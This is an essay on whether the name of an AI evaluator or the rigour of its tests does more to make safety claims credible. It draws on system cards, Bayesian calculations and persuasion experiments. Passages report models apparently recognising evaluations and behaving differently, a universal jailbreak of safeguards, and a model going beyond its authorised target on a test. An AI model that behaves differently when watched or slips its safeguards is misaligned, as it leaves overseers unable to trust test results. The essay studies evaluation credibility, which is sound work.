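# Whether evaluator identity outweighs evaluation rigour in making AI safety claims credible

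## What does it mean for an evaluator's name to outweigh its methods?

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour before release. They report the results in a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards at release. System cards contain safety claims, which are public statements that a model's risks are acceptably low or adequately controlled. Officials, businesses and ordinary users have to decide how far to believe these claims, and very few of them can repeat the tests. They can rely on the quality of the testing, as far as they can judge it, on the name of whoever ran or endorsed the tests, or both. Experiments can partly show how much weight people give to each, but only once the terms are defined.

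### One claim and the evidence behind it

On 1 September 2026 the company Anthropic published a card of more than 200 pages for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model that differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers the risk that AI could automate AI research and so speed up progress enough to threaten international security, among other risks. In the executive summary Anthropic rates this risk as low, and adds that external testing by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, "produced findings consistent with this assessment".

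A reader who stops there has learned METR's verdict but not how it tested the model. METR's own account of the testing comes nearly forty pages later. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one member of staff. It also had access to the model for ten business days and set it three tasks. Mythos 5.1 did very well in a contest to train a small language model quickly, where a clear score shows progress. It fell short of experts on open-ended research and conceptual argument, which require more judgement. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. Two footnotes qualify this conclusion. METR also used a source it could not disclose, and it did not set out to verify whether the model stayed below any particular threshold in Anthropic's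 policies. On its website, METR (2026) adds that the agreement was unpaid and that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it. The terms were the same for the successor model, Mythos 5.2, which METR (2026) assessed that autumn.

A reader can check some of this. Fable 5.1 is open to general use, so a skilled reader could run it on public tasks similar to those METR chose. The reader can also compare the verdict with Anthropic's stated threshold, which is met if the model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI has brought about a "dramatic acceleration" of progress. But the reader can't check most of Anthropic's reasons for the verdict. Anthropic says its main reason is that staff used the model in their daily work and it did not seem close to replacing them, but the card contains no specific examples from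 that use. Anthropic also points to internal measures of research speed, many of which it considers sensitive and has removed from the public version of its risk report.

Giving the evaluator deeper access does not solve this problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much more internal information than the ten-day exercise. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Although the inquiry was more thorough, readers still had to take most of it on METR's word.

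### The parties and the audiences

Developers do most of the testing. Anthropic ran the majority of the evaluations of its September models in-house. Governments also test models through AI safety institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but they do not test every release. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that AISI had no part in the pre-release testing of that model. Commercial auditors and non-profits such as METR test models too. Testing by any body other than the developer counts as third-party evaluation, whoever pays for it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want private evaluators, both for-profit and non-profit, to grow into something like the accounting profession, examining confidential material and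 publishing conclusions that outsiders can rely on.

The audiences for a safety claim are the public, policymakers and experts, who differ in how much they could check. Most of the public will see the claim in a headline, if at all. Policymakers have staff and can sometimes demand documents, but have little time for any one model. Experts can read the methods and find the gaps, but Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely reveals the precise conditions of a test, or whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding.

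Experts also rely on evaluators' names. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a long commentary on the successor model's card, Mowshowitz (2026) rejects Anthropic's judgement about automated research and cites METR's estimate that AI speeds up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. That estimate comes from the assessment whose best evidence Anthropic largely redacted, so a critic who distrusts Anthropic's judgement must still trust METR's number.

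### Identity, rigour and credibility

Evaluator identity means who ran or endorsed a test, including the type of organisation, its funding, its ties to the developer and its reputation. Evaluation rigour means how likely the test is to detect real hazards without raising false alarms, given its design, access, time and analysis.

Evaluations by the same organisation can differ greatly in rigour. METR's name is on the ten-day exercise, the later assessment with deep access, and *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. For that review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from a document that Anthropic had written, and they call the result relatively lightweight. "METR has looked at it" would be true in all three cases. A strong name can also be attached to an incomplete test. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government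 evals* describes how AISI, in six hours of expert work, found a universal jailbreak, a general way round the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said that it had dealt with the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final configuration, so it could not say whether the released safeguards worked.

Outsiders have trouble telling whether an evaluation is rigorous, even when a company reports a lot about it. One threat to rigour is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently because of it, which would keep a hazard hidden. Anthropic looked for signs in its models' internal workings that such recognition had shaped a choice. It found them in 35% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.1 and 43% for Mythos 5.2, according to figures that cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, takes from the newer model's card. cheema objects that Anthropic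 offers little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. Thorough documentation would not establish rigour either. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a common format for reporting AI tests, includes a completeness score but warns that developers may present a high score as proof of a good evaluation, when it measures only the documentation.

Credibility is how far an audience believes a claim, as distinct from how far the evidence justifies believing it. OpenAI announced that its model GPT-6 Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases on a new test, compared with 48% for an earlier model without its production safeguards. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a clarification that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Anyone who had read the 0% as a guarantee had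 believed more than the test could support.

People can also dismiss sound work because a company did it. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded in *Independent Evaluations* (2024) that internal evaluations were, at that time, more mature and robust than independent ones. It also warned that companies may judge themselves more leniently than outsiders would.

### What "outweigh" has to mean

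NTIA treats both identity and rigour as supports of credibility. It considers independence crucial to public trust, and disclosure of an audit's scope and method critical if people are to find the audit credible. Both claims are plausible, but they leave open which matters more. Researchers could test this by keeping the safety claim the same, varying the evaluator and the test method separately, and recording how many people accept the claim. Identity outweighs rigour if moving from the least to the most trusted evaluator changes acceptance more than moving from the weakest to the strongest method.

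Whether an evaluator's name outweighs its methods depends on how widely researchers vary each. If they compare an AI company with a national institute, but a nine-day "weak" test with a ten-day "strong" one, identity will have the larger effect. If they compare two respected non-profits, but a year-long audit with an afternoon's work, rigour will. Neither result means much, because the choice of range produced it. A fair study sets both ranges to match the evaluations audiences actually encounter.

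Brundage and colleagues offer a scale for audit methods with four AI Assurance Levels. Level 1 is the peak of current practice, and auditors at the lower levels rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, they see more non-public information and examine the company as a whole. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible; at level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. An experiment that used level 4 as its rigorous evaluation would therefore measure reactions to a hypothetical audit.

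Asking survey respondents only "whom do you trust to test AI?" cannot show whether an evaluator's name outweighs its methods, because the answers rank evaluators without varying the methods. A respondent who picks a government institute may also be assuming, often reasonably, that institutes test more thoroughly, in which case the answer is partly about rigour. The record of real releases has a similar defect. If the evaluators with the best reputations also get the best access, an observer cannot tell whether the reputation or the access persuaded people.

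### How experiments pull the two apart

In a randomised vignette study, each participant reads a short description of a situation in which the researchers vary one or a few details at random. One participant might read that a national institute tested a model for three months, while another reads the same text with the company's own staff in place of the institute. Because versions are assigned at random, the groups are alike on average in everything else, so a difference in acceptance larger than chance would explain must come from the changed detail. Two details with two versions each make four groups. The figures below are invented.

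| Share who accept the safety claim | Weak test | Strong test |
|---|---|---|
| Distrusted evaluator | 20% | 30% |
| Trusted evaluator | 45% | 75% |

A main effect is the average change that one detail makes. Replacing the distrusted evaluator with the trusted one adds 25 percentage points when the test is weak and 45 when it is strong, so the main effect of identity is 35 points. Strengthening the test adds 10 points for the distrusted evaluator and 30 for the trusted one, so the main effect of rigour is 20 points. Identity has the larger main effect, so it outweighs rigour here by the definition above.

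The table also contains an interaction, meaning that the effect of one detail depends on the other. The stronger test adds 20 points more when respondents trust the evaluator than when they distrust it. These imaginary respondents do care about method, but they give most of the credit for it to an evaluator they already trust. The main effects alone would not show this.

A small change in the design can give rigour the larger effect. Suppose the researchers replace the weak test with the evaluator's assurance alone, which 5% of respondents accept from the distrusted evaluator and 10% from the trusted one. The main effect of identity falls to 25 points and that of rigour rises to 45. The respondents and their opinions are the same, so the change comes only from extending the range of rigour downwards.

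A conjoint experiment applies the same logic to many features at once. Participants typically compare two profiles. Here, these are safety claims that vary at random in their evaluator, funder, test length, depth of access and whether the full results are public. Participants choose the claim they find more believable, then repeat the task with new profiles. Four evaluators, three funders, three lengths, three depths of access and two publication rules make 216 combinations. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) explains that estimating the effect of each combination separately is not feasible in designs of this size.

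Researchers therefore usually estimate the average marginal component effect (AMCE). *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines it as the average change in the probability that people choose a profile when one attribute moves from a reference level to another, holding the other attributes fixed and then averaging over the mix in which they occur. In symbols:

AMCE = E[ Ȳ(ℓ, A₋ⱼ) − Ȳ(ℓ₀, A₋ⱼ) ]

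Here Ȳ is the average rate at which people choose a profile, ℓ is the level of interest (say, a government institute), ℓ₀ is the reference level (say, the developer), and A₋ⱼ is all the other attributes. To look for an interaction, researchers compute the same quantity within a subset of profiles, such as those with a strong test.

The averaging matters whenever identity and rigour interact. In the original table, which has equal numbers of weak and strong tests, the effect of identity is 35 points. If four fifths of the profiles had strong tests, it would be 41, even if responses to each profile stayed the same.

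According to *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024), an attribute's importance in a conjoint experiment can differ from its importance in the real world, and may shift with the number of attributes shown. Attributes that matter far more than the rest are likely to keep their rank, but a narrow lead for identity in a study with five attributes might disappear in one with nine. The conjoint layout also probably favours rigour, because a profile puts the evaluator and the method next to each other, whereas Anthropic's card has METR's name on the second page and its ten days of access on the fortieth.

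Finally, participants see only a description of the test. Someone who has no idea what an evaluator can do in ten days of access has no basis for giving more credit to a longer evaluation. If acceptance barely rises when the method improves, participants may not care about the method, or they may not have been able to tell from the description that it was better. Researchers can separate these explanations by asking participants how thorough each test seemed.

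## How much should a reader's belief depend on who ran the test?

A reader who cannot judge a safety test can still judge the people who ran it, and most readers have to rely partly on the evaluator's name. Textbooks on critical thinking have traditionally treated this as a fallacy because an argument should be judged by its content, but that standard is too strict for safety claims. How much weight the name deserves depends on how good the test was, and a short calculation shows how the two combine.

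### Taking someone's word

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher Hardwig (1985) argued that people can have good reasons for a belief without having any of the evidence for it. In his view, people are rational to accept an investigator's answer if they have good reasons to think that she has good reasons for it, even if they could not carry out the investigation, assess the evidence or fully understand it. Hardwig says that denying this means calling a very large share of beliefs in any complex society irrational, and implies that people become less rational as their society learns more.

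Experts are often in the same position. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups analysed millions of pictures to isolate 47 events. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number. Hardwig adds that a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. In METR's ten-day assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, much of the evidence came from Anthropic, so a reader who relies on that assessment also relies indirectly on Anthropic.

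Hardwig concludes that laypeople should usually defer to experts. They may raise objections, but they must let the experts judge them. Grundmann's stricter "Preemption View" holds that once people learn what an authority believes, they should stop treating their own reasoning on the question as evidence. *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy* (2023) objects that this framing of expertise is easy to read as assuming a natural hierarchy of intelligence.

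As an exception, Hardwig says a layperson can rationally refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. For AI safety claims, this exception matters almost as much as the rule, because the people who know an AI model best usually work for the company that sells it.

### Choosing whom to believe

Hardwig thinks that when experts disagree and nobody can rank them, laypeople must suspend belief or choose on some non-rational basis. Goldman (2001) is more hopeful in *Experts*. He lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use to choose between two experts: the arguments they give, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of their competence (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

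Experts' arguments are of limited help to a novice who can't assess the technical steps. A novice may notice that one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, but a well-coached speaker can give the same impression. Experts' interests are easier to find out about. Goldman cites a study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the analyses sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

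Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. In 2000, only an expert could say whether Santa Fe would have a solar eclipse on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to check the prediction. Some claims about AI models also become checkable. If an evaluator says a model cannot do a task and the public later finds that it can, anyone can see that the evaluator was wrong. A record of approvals is harder to interpret. An evaluator that has approved ten models, none of which caused a disaster, has shown little if nine or ten of them would have been harmless anyway.

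In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) doubts that novices can reliably apply Goldman's criteria in a live dispute. Judging whether scientists agree for good reasons or out of conformity requires knowing how much they ought to rely on each other, which takes expertise in the field. Each side can also accuse the other of bias. For example, climate sceptics have funders, and climate scientists depend on grants. Levy concludes that people use the criteria mainly to extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones.

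His objection is a serious one for AI evaluation. A novice can learn that METR worked unpaid and that Anthropic could review and edit its summary, but it is much harder to work out how much to discount the summary because of those terms. The terms may still be relevant even if the discount is hard to quantify, and one can ask what effect it would have if the reader had a rough figure for it.

### Honesty and rigour in one calculation

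Suppose an evaluator tests an AI model that is either safe or unsafe. The test catches an unsafe model with probability *d* and passes a safe one 95% of the time. The evaluator gives the true result with probability *r* and otherwise reports a "pass". Here *d* represents rigour and *r* represents honesty in a broad sense. Anything that could keep a bad result from readers lowers *r*, including a contract that lets the developer edit the report.

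These two quantities correspond roughly to the two parts of source credibility, which are whether an audience thinks a source can know the truth and whether it thinks the source will tell it. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, call these parts expertise and trustworthiness, and illustrate them with a carpenter who knows a great deal about wood but may recommend the wrong kind if she has a surplus of it to sell.

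A safe model gets a reported pass unless the test wrongly fails it and the evaluator says so, which happens with probability 0.05*r*. An unsafe model gets one unless the test catches it and the evaluator says so, which happens with probability *rd*. The likelihood ratio, meaning how much more probable a reported pass is if the model is safe than if it is unsafe, is therefore:

LR(pass) = (1 − 0.05r) / (1 − rd)

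Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief given new evidence, multiplies the odds that the model is safe by this ratio. A reader who starts out 60% confident that the model is safe has odds of 1.5 to 1. With *r* = 0.95 and *d* = 0.9, the ratio is 0.9525/0.145, or about 6.6, which raises the odds to about 9.9 to 1, or a probability of 91%. The other combinations of *r* and *d* change the odds far less.

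| Belief that the model is safe after a reported pass (60% before) | Weak test (d = 0.3) | Strong test (d = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator that usually hides failures (r = 0.3) | 62% | 67% |
| Evaluator that nearly always reports them (r = 0.95) | 67% | 91% |

Honesty and rigour enter the calculation mainly as a product, since *r* otherwise appears only in the term 0.05*r*, which never exceeds 0.05. An honest evaluator with a weak test therefore leaves the reader in almost the same place as a dishonest one with a strong test. Replacing the weak test with the strong one adds 24 percentage points to the reader's belief if the evaluator is honest, but only 5 if it is not. With *r* at 0.3, even a test that caught every unsafe model would raise belief only to 68%. A reader who gives little credit for better methods at a distrusted company may therefore be reasoning well.

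All this assumes that the reader knows *d*. Suppose instead that the reader doesn't know which of the two tests the evaluator ran and thinks them equally likely, so that *d* averages 0.6. A reported pass then raises belief to 77% if *r* is 0.95 and to 64% if it is 0.3, whichever test the evaluator ran. Such a reader is right to consider who the evaluator is but can't take its methods into account, which also affects what a company gains by paying for better ones. The evaluator's name may also carry some information about *d* if its tests are usually of similar quality, but the quality of METR's tests varies.

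The drug analyses give a rough idea of how low *r* could be. If the two kinds of sponsor had funded analyses of similar drugs by similar methods, and the non-profits' analysts had reported everything, the companies' analysts would have reported only about 13% of the unfavourable results they found. With *r* at 0.13 and *d* at 0.9, a reported pass raises a reader's belief from 60% to only 63%. The assumptions are generous, though. Companies may have paid for analyses of the drugs they expected to do well, in which case the gap would overstate the dishonesty.

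The philosopher Mizrahi argues more generally that appeals to expert opinion are weak, because studies of expert performance suggest that an expert's judgement that something is true does not make it significantly more likely to be true. In the terms used here, *d* would be close to 0.05, the rate at which the test fails safe models, so a reported pass would be almost no evidence of safety, even from a perfectly honest evaluator. His argument applies best to an evaluator's overall impression of a model, and has less force against a test that has caught known hazards at a measured rate.

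### Counting endorsements

Companies sometimes cite several outside evaluators, but how much each one adds depends on whether it ran its own test. Two honest evaluators that each run a weak test (*r* = 0.95, *d* = 0.3) should raise belief from 60% to about 73%, provided their errors are unrelated. If the second only reads the first one's report and repeats its verdict, belief should stay at 67%, the level after the first test alone.

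Goldman proves the general point with likelihood ratios. Let X and Y be two experts who both believe a hypothesis H. Y's agreement adds something only if:

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

A guru's follower fails this condition because he agrees with the guru whether the guru is right or wrong. So does someone who agrees with X only 40% of the time, if that rate is the same whether X is right or wrong. To meet the condition, Y needs some chance of noticing an error that X missed, by investigating separately or by checking X's reasons critically. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that the principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. The condition is still a useful test of any endorsement. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report used only Anthropic's own document, so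 it could catch bad reasoning but would have had much more trouble catching a false statement of fact.

### When the evaluator reports a failure

A reported failure is quite different. It occurs with probability *rd* if the model is unsafe and 0.05*r* if it is safe, so *r* cancels out:

LR(fail) = rd / 0.05r = d / 0.05

With the strong test, a reported failure is 18 times as probable if the model is unsafe as if it is safe, and a reader's belief in the model's safety falls from 60% to 8%. With the weak test, a reported failure is 6 times as probable, and belief falls to 20%. These figures are the same whether an evaluator reports 95% of the failures it finds or 30%. This is why an admission against interest (a statement that damages the person who makes it) is believable from anyone. If a developer's own staff say that its model failed a safety test, the reader has to consider how good the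 test was but can ignore the developer's motives.

The result is fragile because it assumes that a dishonest evaluator never invents failures. Suppose that an evaluator with *r* = 0.3 and a strong test says "fail" in one in ten of its dishonest reports, whatever the test found. The ratio drops from 18 to 4, and belief in safety falls only to 27%. An evaluator might invent failures to look strict, and a developer might exaggerate a dangerous ability to make its product seem powerful, so an admission is not always against the speaker's interest.

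A commercial rival or a hostile government has the opposite bias, towards reporting failure. Suppose such an evaluator reports the true result with probability *r* and otherwise reports a failure. If *r* is 0.3, a reported failure on the strong test lowers belief in safety from 60% only to 53%, compared with 8% if the evaluator never invents failures. But *r* cancels out of the calculation for a reported pass, which raises belief to 93% however dishonest the evaluator is. A Chinese state laboratory that cleared an American model, or an American one that cleared a Chinese model, would therefore give unusually good evidence of safety. So the reader needs to know the direction of an evaluator's bias as well as its size.

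### How people combine source and content

Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, derived a similar prediction from a more general calculation, in which a source is reliable with some probability and otherwise adds noise. This calculation implies that the effects of source and content on belief should multiply, and that a partly reliable source can raise belief only so far. They ran two experiments to test whether people's reasoning fits the first prediction.

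In the first study, 97 sixth-form students in South Wales read short dialogues. In one, Dave tells Jimmy that a new drug is safe because experiments have found no side effects. Dave had read about either one experiment or fifty, in either the journal *Science* or a junk email. Other dialogues concerned a genetically modified crop, a games console and a dress in a shop. The students rated from 0 to 10 how convinced Jimmy should be. Ratings rose with a better source and with more evidence, and were especially high when the two were combined. The reported statistics imply that going from one experiment to fifty added about 2.3 points when the source was reliable and 1.3 when it was not, and that changing the source had roughly one and a half times the effect of changing the amount of evidence.

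In the second experiment, the ranking was reversed, and the content of the message had a much larger effect than its source. Hahn and colleagues asked 120 Cardiff undergraduates how strongly they believed that an energy drink would increase their energy, first after a slogan and then after a longer message. The longer message came from either a junk email or an independent consumer watchdog, and it offered statistics, celebrity testimonials or remarks about the drink's bubbles. The watchdog was significantly more persuasive than the email only when the message used testimonials. With statistics, the two sources were about equally persuasive.

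Hahn and colleagues count both interactions as support for the Bayesian account, since strong evidence leaves less room for further change. The result with the statistics fits that account slightly less well, because there should be a low limit on how much a junk email can persuade anyone. The statistical message mentioned independent scientific tests, so participants may have trusted the laboratories and ignored the email. Each group also had only 20 people, too few to rule out a moderate difference. The two experiments mainly confirm that whether identity or rigour matters more depends on how widely each varies, and *Science* and a junk email differ much more in credibility than most pairs of AI evaluators do.

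In *The Appeal to Expert Opinion* (2015), Harris, Hahn and colleagues found that people's numerical ratings of arguments from expert opinion were broadly consistent with a Bayesian account. Psychologists in a rival tradition hold that people judge source and content largely by two different routes of thought, which they use in different circumstances.

### When the claim changes trust in the source

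The calculation so far has treated *r* as fixed, but a reader can also learn about the evaluator from what it reports. Suppose a reader thinks an evaluator with a strong test is equally likely to be completely honest or to pass every model. If the reader was 60% confident that the model was safe, a reported pass should lower their probability that the evaluator is honest from 50% to 38%. If they were only 20% confident, that probability should fall to 21%. The more sceptical reader ends up a little more confident in the model but much less confident in the evaluator, and will give the evaluator's next report less weight.

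Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, tested whether a claim changes how reliable people think its speaker is. Some participants read a surprising claim, such as "One of the best remedies against a severe cough is valium", while others read an expected one, such as that the best remedy is plenty to drink. The speaker was either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. One group of 131 people, recruited largely through Lund University, rated the speaker's reliability from 0 to 10 before and after reading the claim. On average, an expected claim raised the rating by 0.45 and a surprising one lowered it by 1.12.

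When Collins and colleagues repeated this with 79 people on the online platform Mechanical Turk, the rise reappeared (0.51), but the fall was only 0.2 and the data were inconclusive about whether it was real. In a third, indirect test, 416 people read that a speaker had made an expected or a surprising claim to someone else, and then rated a second, neutral claim by the same speaker. Their ratings were 0.64 points higher after the expected claim. So there is fair evidence that people trust a source less after it makes a surprising claim, though the effect is small and one direct test was inconclusive.

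Participants had no proof that the surprising claims were false, and a sound evaluation can also produce surprising results. An institute that clears a model the public believes is dangerous may therefore lose trust even if it is right. Agreement from other evaluators can restore that trust. In the experiments by Madsen and colleagues, participants lost trust in a source that reported something unlikely, regained it as further sources agreed, and lost some again when they learned that the sources shared a background. Evaluators who all work from the developer's data would be open to the same suspicion.

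### When doubting the source becomes an error

An *ad hominem* argument attacks the speaker instead of the claim. Hardwig holds that such arguments are not always fallacious, and that they carry more weight when laypeople make them than when the expert's peers do. Peers can test the expert's argument and so will expose a biased colleague, whereas laypeople can only accept or reject it. Collins and colleagues similarly say that the source has no obvious relevance when the audience can check all the relevant facts, and that most real arguments fall between that case and complete reliance on another's word.

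The discount should therefore apply only to the part of a safety claim that rests on the evaluator's word. Outsiders cannot inspect the staff experience behind Anthropic's judgement about automated research, so they can reasonably discount that judgement because of the company's interests. But dismissing a public benchmark score on the same grounds, after rerunning the benchmark and getting the same result, would be an *ad hominem* error. The rerun confirms only the score, not whether the benchmark can detect the hazard, which is a question about *d*.

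Some people go further and treat a distrusted source's assurance as evidence of the opposite. In the two experiments Collins and colleagues ran on this, hearing a claim from an unreliable speaker lowered belief in it by 0.72 and 1.73 points. In the calculation above, a reported pass cannot lower belief in a model's safety as long as the test fails unsafe models more often than safe ones. If *r* is zero, belief stays at 60%. To go below that, a reader would need some reason, other than a general dislike of the company, to think that it gives more assurances about its unsafe models than about its safe ones.

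A reader who discounts a developer's "pass" because of the developer's interests should be equally ready to discount a "fail" from someone who gains by it. Goldman's advice to prefer the unbiased expert applies when a novice has excellent evidence of bias in one expert, no such evidence about the other, and no other basis for choosing. Those conditions rarely hold in arguments about AI, where developers have products to sell and their critics may have competing products, donors, or careers built on warnings.

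## When do people judge a message by its source?

Bayes' rule combines information about the evaluator and the test, but a reader who skims a safety report may never reach the description of the test. Since at least the 1930s, psychologists have studied when people judge a message by its source rather than its content. This seems to depend mainly on how much people care about the subject, how much they already know and think about it, and how clear the message is.

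### The same article under different names

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale history students a booklet of four short articles on current controversies. One was about whether anyone could yet build an atomic-powered submarine. Some copies named the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as its source at the end, and others named the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Five days earlier, 94% of students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, compared with 1% for *Pravda*. The main analysis covers the 61 students who attended all three sessions.

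Right after students read an article, a net 23.0% of opinions had moved towards its position when the source was trusted, compared with 6.6% when it was not. Students learned the facts about equally well from both, answering 84% and 82% of quiz questions correctly, so they had absorbed the distrusted articles without accepting them. The gap in opinion change varied a lot by topic. It was 36 percentage points for submarines, but on the future of cinemas a distrusted gossip columnist was slightly more persuasive than *Fortune* magazine.

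Four weeks later, the overall gap had gone. The net change had fallen to about 12% for trusted sources and risen to 14% for distrusted ones. Psychologists call the delayed rise a "sleeper effect". To explain it, Hovland and Weiss suppose that people learn and forget an article's content at the same rate whoever wrote it. At first, people don't accept the content if they distrust the source, but they gradually stop connecting the two, even if they could still recall the source when asked.

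The experiment can't show whether source or content matters more, because Hovland and Weiss did not vary the quality of the arguments. They also had no neutral source for comparison, so it is unclear whether Oppenheimer increased the articles' influence or *Pravda* reduced it.

### Two theories of when arguments count

In Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, the way a source influences people depends on how much they think about the arguments, or "elaboration". Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) summarise the model in *Persuasion by a Single Route* before criticising it. People think more when they are motivated and able to, so a personal stake increases elaboration and distraction reduces it. Those who think a lot judge the arguments (the "central route"), while those who think very little rely on a cue such as the speaker's expertise (the "peripheral route"). Between these extremes,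 the source can affect whether people examine the message closely. The source can also be part of the argument, as when an attractive person advertises a beauty product.

Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model explains in more detail when people stop thinking. Chaiken and Ledgerwood write in *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing* that people want to be confident enough in a judgement while making as little effort as possible. They start with a simple rule (a heuristic) such as "experts know best". If it leaves them less confident than they want to be, and they can think further, they study the arguments until the gap closes. Higher stakes widen the gap by raising the confidence they want.

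In this model, the rule and the arguments can influence people at the same time. The source has less influence when the arguments contradict it and more when they agree with it. If the arguments are ambiguous, the source can affect how people interpret them. People defending a cherished view may also choose their rule to suit it, trusting experts who agree with them and dismissing the rest as outsiders.

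Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, had students read an interview with a university administrator who either praised or insulted undergraduates and gave either two or six arguments for a proposal. Students who expected to discuss the proposal later responded to the number of arguments but not to how likable he was. The others did the reverse. About ten days later, opinion changes based on the arguments had lasted better than those based on his likability.

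### Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman's exam experiment

In Chaiken's experiment, people could notice that there were six arguments without thinking about any of them. *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) therefore kept the number of arguments at eight and varied their quality. In the study, 145 Missouri undergraduates heard a tape arguing that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. The exam would start either the next year, when it would affect them, or in ten years. The tape's content supposedly came from either a commission chaired by a Princeton professor or a class at a local high school. A typical strong argument was that such exams had reversed a decline in test scores at other universities, while a typical weak one was that a friend of the author had taken such an exam and now had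 a prestigious academic job.

The table gives students' average attitudes to the exam on a standardised scale, where higher scores are more favourable. A comparison group that heard no tape scored −0.18.

| | Expert source | Non-expert source |
|---|---|---|
| Exam next year, strong arguments | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Exam next year, weak arguments | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| Exam in ten years, strong arguments | 0.40 | −0.12 |
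| Exam in ten years, weak arguments | 0.25 | −0.64 |

When the exam was a year away, strong arguments raised the average by 1.1 and an expert source by only 0.1. When it was ten years away, the expert source raised it by 0.7 and strong arguments by 0.3, a difference that was not statistically significant.

However, the arguments differed more in strength than the sources did in expertise. On an 11-point scale, students rated the strong arguments 8.9 and the weak ones 4.5, but they rated the expert source 6.8 and the non-expert source 5.7 for qualifications. This may partly explain why the arguments had so much influence when the exam was close. It can't explain why the source mattered more than the arguments when the exam was ten years away, since the sources and arguments were the same. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, found a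 similar pattern with magazine advertisements, so the result has been repeated, though by largely the same researchers.

### When the arguments are ambiguous

*Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing* (Chaiken and Maheswaran, 1994) added ambiguous arguments. Participants read a favourable description of a new answering machine, the XT-100, attributed to either the magazine *Consumer Reports* or a promotional pamphlet from the retailer Kmart. The arguments in the description were strong, weak or an ambiguous mixture. Some participants were told that their opinions would count heavily and that the machine would go on sale in their area. Others were told that individual opinions were unimportant and that it would go on sale elsewhere. The two sources, three kinds of argument and two levels of importance made twelve groups.

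| Task | Description | What determined attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Unimportant | Any arguments from either source (six groups) | The source alone |
| Important | Weak arguments from *Consumer Reports*, or strong ones from Kmart | The arguments alone |
| Important | Strong arguments from *Consumer Reports*, or weak ones from Kmart | Both, independently |
| Important | Ambiguous arguments from either source | Both, and the source also changed how people read the arguments |

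Participants also listed their thoughts about the description. Among those who read the ambiguous version, even people who took the task seriously had more favourable thoughts about the machine if they believed the text came from *Consumer Reports*.

Chaiken and Ledgerwood also describe a 1998 experiment by Darke and colleagues, who told students that 80% of their fellow students supported or opposed a comprehensive exam. The figure came from a poll of either ten students or 1,000. Students whom the exam would affect gave more weight to the larger poll. The others were persuaded regardless of the poll's size, even though sample size is one of the simplest signs of rigour.

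### How much prior views matter

*Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes*, by Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, combined 53 data sets from 4,502 participants. It measured the effect of a credible source by *d*, the difference between two groups' average attitudes divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. The average *d* was 0.35 immediately after the message and 0.21 at a later test.

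| Audience | Immediate effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| No prior attitude, low or moderate knowledge | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| No prior attitude, high knowledge | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Prior attitude, low or moderate knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Prior attitude, high knowledge | 0.24 | 0.16 |

If attitudes follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.75 means the average person who hears from the credible source is more persuaded than 77% of those who hear from the other source. With a *d* of 0.24, the figure is 59%.

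Reminders may stop the effect from fading. In a 1953 experiment by Kelman and Hovland, the source effect began at 0.35. Three weeks later it was 0.75 among people whom the researchers reminded of the source and 0.02 among the rest. Each group had fewer than 100 people, so the size of the rise is uncertain.

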